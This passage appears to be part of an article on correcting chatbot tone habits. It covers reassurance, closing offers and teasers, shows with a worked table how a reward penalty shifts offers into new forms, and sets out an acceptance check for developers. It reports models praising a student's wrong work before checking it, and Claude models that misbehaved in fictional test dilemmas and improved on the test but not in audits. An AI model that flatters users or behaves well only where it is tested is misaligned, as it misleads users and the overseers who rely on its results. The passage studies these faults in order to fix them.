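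GPT‑5.3 Instant also begins with "Yes", then wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution, and tells the student "your process is strong". OpenAI reasonably prefers the newer answer because it recovers. Still, both models approved the work before checking it, and a student who read only the first line would have handed in the wrong answer. A test that counted offers and compliments would have flagged little in either opening.

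OpenAI doesn't mention tone in its notes on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model for complex work released in July. A later model, GPT‑6 Astra, did well in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, but we can't tell from the results which of the earlier changes helped.

### How one kind of offer replaces another

ChatGPT's closing offers changed form while people kept complaining about them. The petition of August 2025 objected to offers phrased as questions. By early 2026, PCWorld's columnist saw "If you want" instead, and in March users were getting teasers.

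When OpenAI announced the 16 March correction, it gave three examples of teaser-style phrasing: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". But "If you want" also introduces plain offers, such as one to check the rest of a rental contract. Training a model to avoid those words could remove useful offers without removing teasers such as "Most people get the last step wrong".

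Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its attempts to reduce one kind of offer produced the next. The mathematics of reward training shows how this could happen. A penalty of *c* multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−*c*/*β*), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model ends its answers to a certain request with a question offer 80% of the time, an "If you want" offer 15% of the time and no offer 5% of the time. With *c* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the penalty multiplies a probability by about 0.018:

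| Ending | Before | After a penalty on question offers | After a penalty on all offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question offer | 80% | 7% | 22% |
| "If you want" offer | 15% | 70% | 4% |
| No offer | 5% | 23% | 74% |

A developer who searched only for question offers after the first penalty would report a fall from 80% to 7%, but users would still get an offer 77% of the time. Most of the probability taken from question offers went to the ending that was already next most likely, which was another kind of offer.

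The penalty and the test should therefore depend on what the ending does. A judge can look for any sentence that proposes further work or hints at information the answer leaves out. Reassurance should also be judged by what it does, since GPT‑5.3 Instant's answer about dating still included denials of three faults after OpenAI had removed "you're not broken". The penalty should apply only to requests with nothing left open, or the model will also stop making useful offers.

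### Corrections that don't spread, or spread too far

A correction may work only on cases like those the developer trained on. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training the models on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits.

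Less direct training worked better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic also wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

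Neither source is about compliments or closing offers, so applying them here takes some inference, but they suggest how a test could mislead a developer. Suppose a developer collects 550 complaints about unasked reassurance, mostly from people who had asked about dating or sleep, then trains the model on better answers for 500 of these cases and tests it on the other 50. The model could get a near-perfect score and still reassure people unasked when they ask about exam results or a rash. To detect this, the developer needs test questions on other subjects, written by someone who hasn't seen the training cases.

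Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest including the reason for a correction in the training data. An example answer could come with a short note that the user asked for a fact and gave no sign of worry. Nobody has shown that this works for tone, but comparing it with training on the answers alone would take little effort.

In the Oxford experiment, by contrast, training for warmth also affected factual accuracy. A correction can therefore miss some of the cases it was meant to fix and damage answers that were fine.

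### An acceptance check

Before changing anything, the developer should write down which results would count as success. They should then run the old and new versions on the same requests, several times each, using the product's real system prompt. The people or models judging the answers shouldn't know which version produced them.

| Check | How to run it | Reject the correction if |
|---|---|---|
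| Misplacement rate | Count the move, in any wording, among requests that don't call for it | The rate hasn't clearly fallen |
| Substitute moves | Read a random sample of new answers in full, looking for anything that does the same job | Another move has replaced much of what went |
| Useful offers and warnings | Count them among requests that do call for them | The loss could exceed a limit set in advance |
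| Accuracy | Ask factual questions, including some from users who sound sad or state a false belief | The model makes more mistakes or agrees with more of the user's |
| User ratings | Have people use one version for several conversations and rate respect, sincerity and pressure | Ratings don't improve, or fall among people who wanted support |
| Long conversations | Run both versions for 20 turns or more and record the rate at each turn | The habit returns later in the conversation |
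| Other languages | Have native speakers write requests and code the answers | The habit remains, or the new tone sounds unnatural |

Checking the limit on lost warnings takes a large test. Suppose the old version gives a necessary warning in 180 of 200 cases (90%) and the new one in 172 (86%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that no warnings were lost, because the results are compatible with anything from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 10. If the developer had decided to accept a loss of at most 2 points, this test is far too small to justify approving the change.

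It is also hard to prove that a rare behavior is gone. If *n* independent answers contain no teasers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The March 2026 test found none in 450 answers to the question about raking a yard, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people use its Instant models, and at that scale even 0.7% could mean many teasers a day.

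Some versions will improve on one measure and get worse on another. One that removes nine in ten misplaced caveats may also lose a few warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines, and no improvement in tone makes up for that. Losing some useful offers is less serious, because users can still ask for the extra help if they think of it.

A correction that works in English may not work in other languages. When it released GPT‑5.3 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Cutting a preamble can make an English answer pleasantly direct but a Japanese one abrupt, so native speakers should decide which phrases are misplaced in their language before anyone counts them.

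The developer should keep the requests used in the check and rerun them whenever the model or its system prompt changes. Anthropic dropped its ban on "genuinely" for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, then restored it for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.
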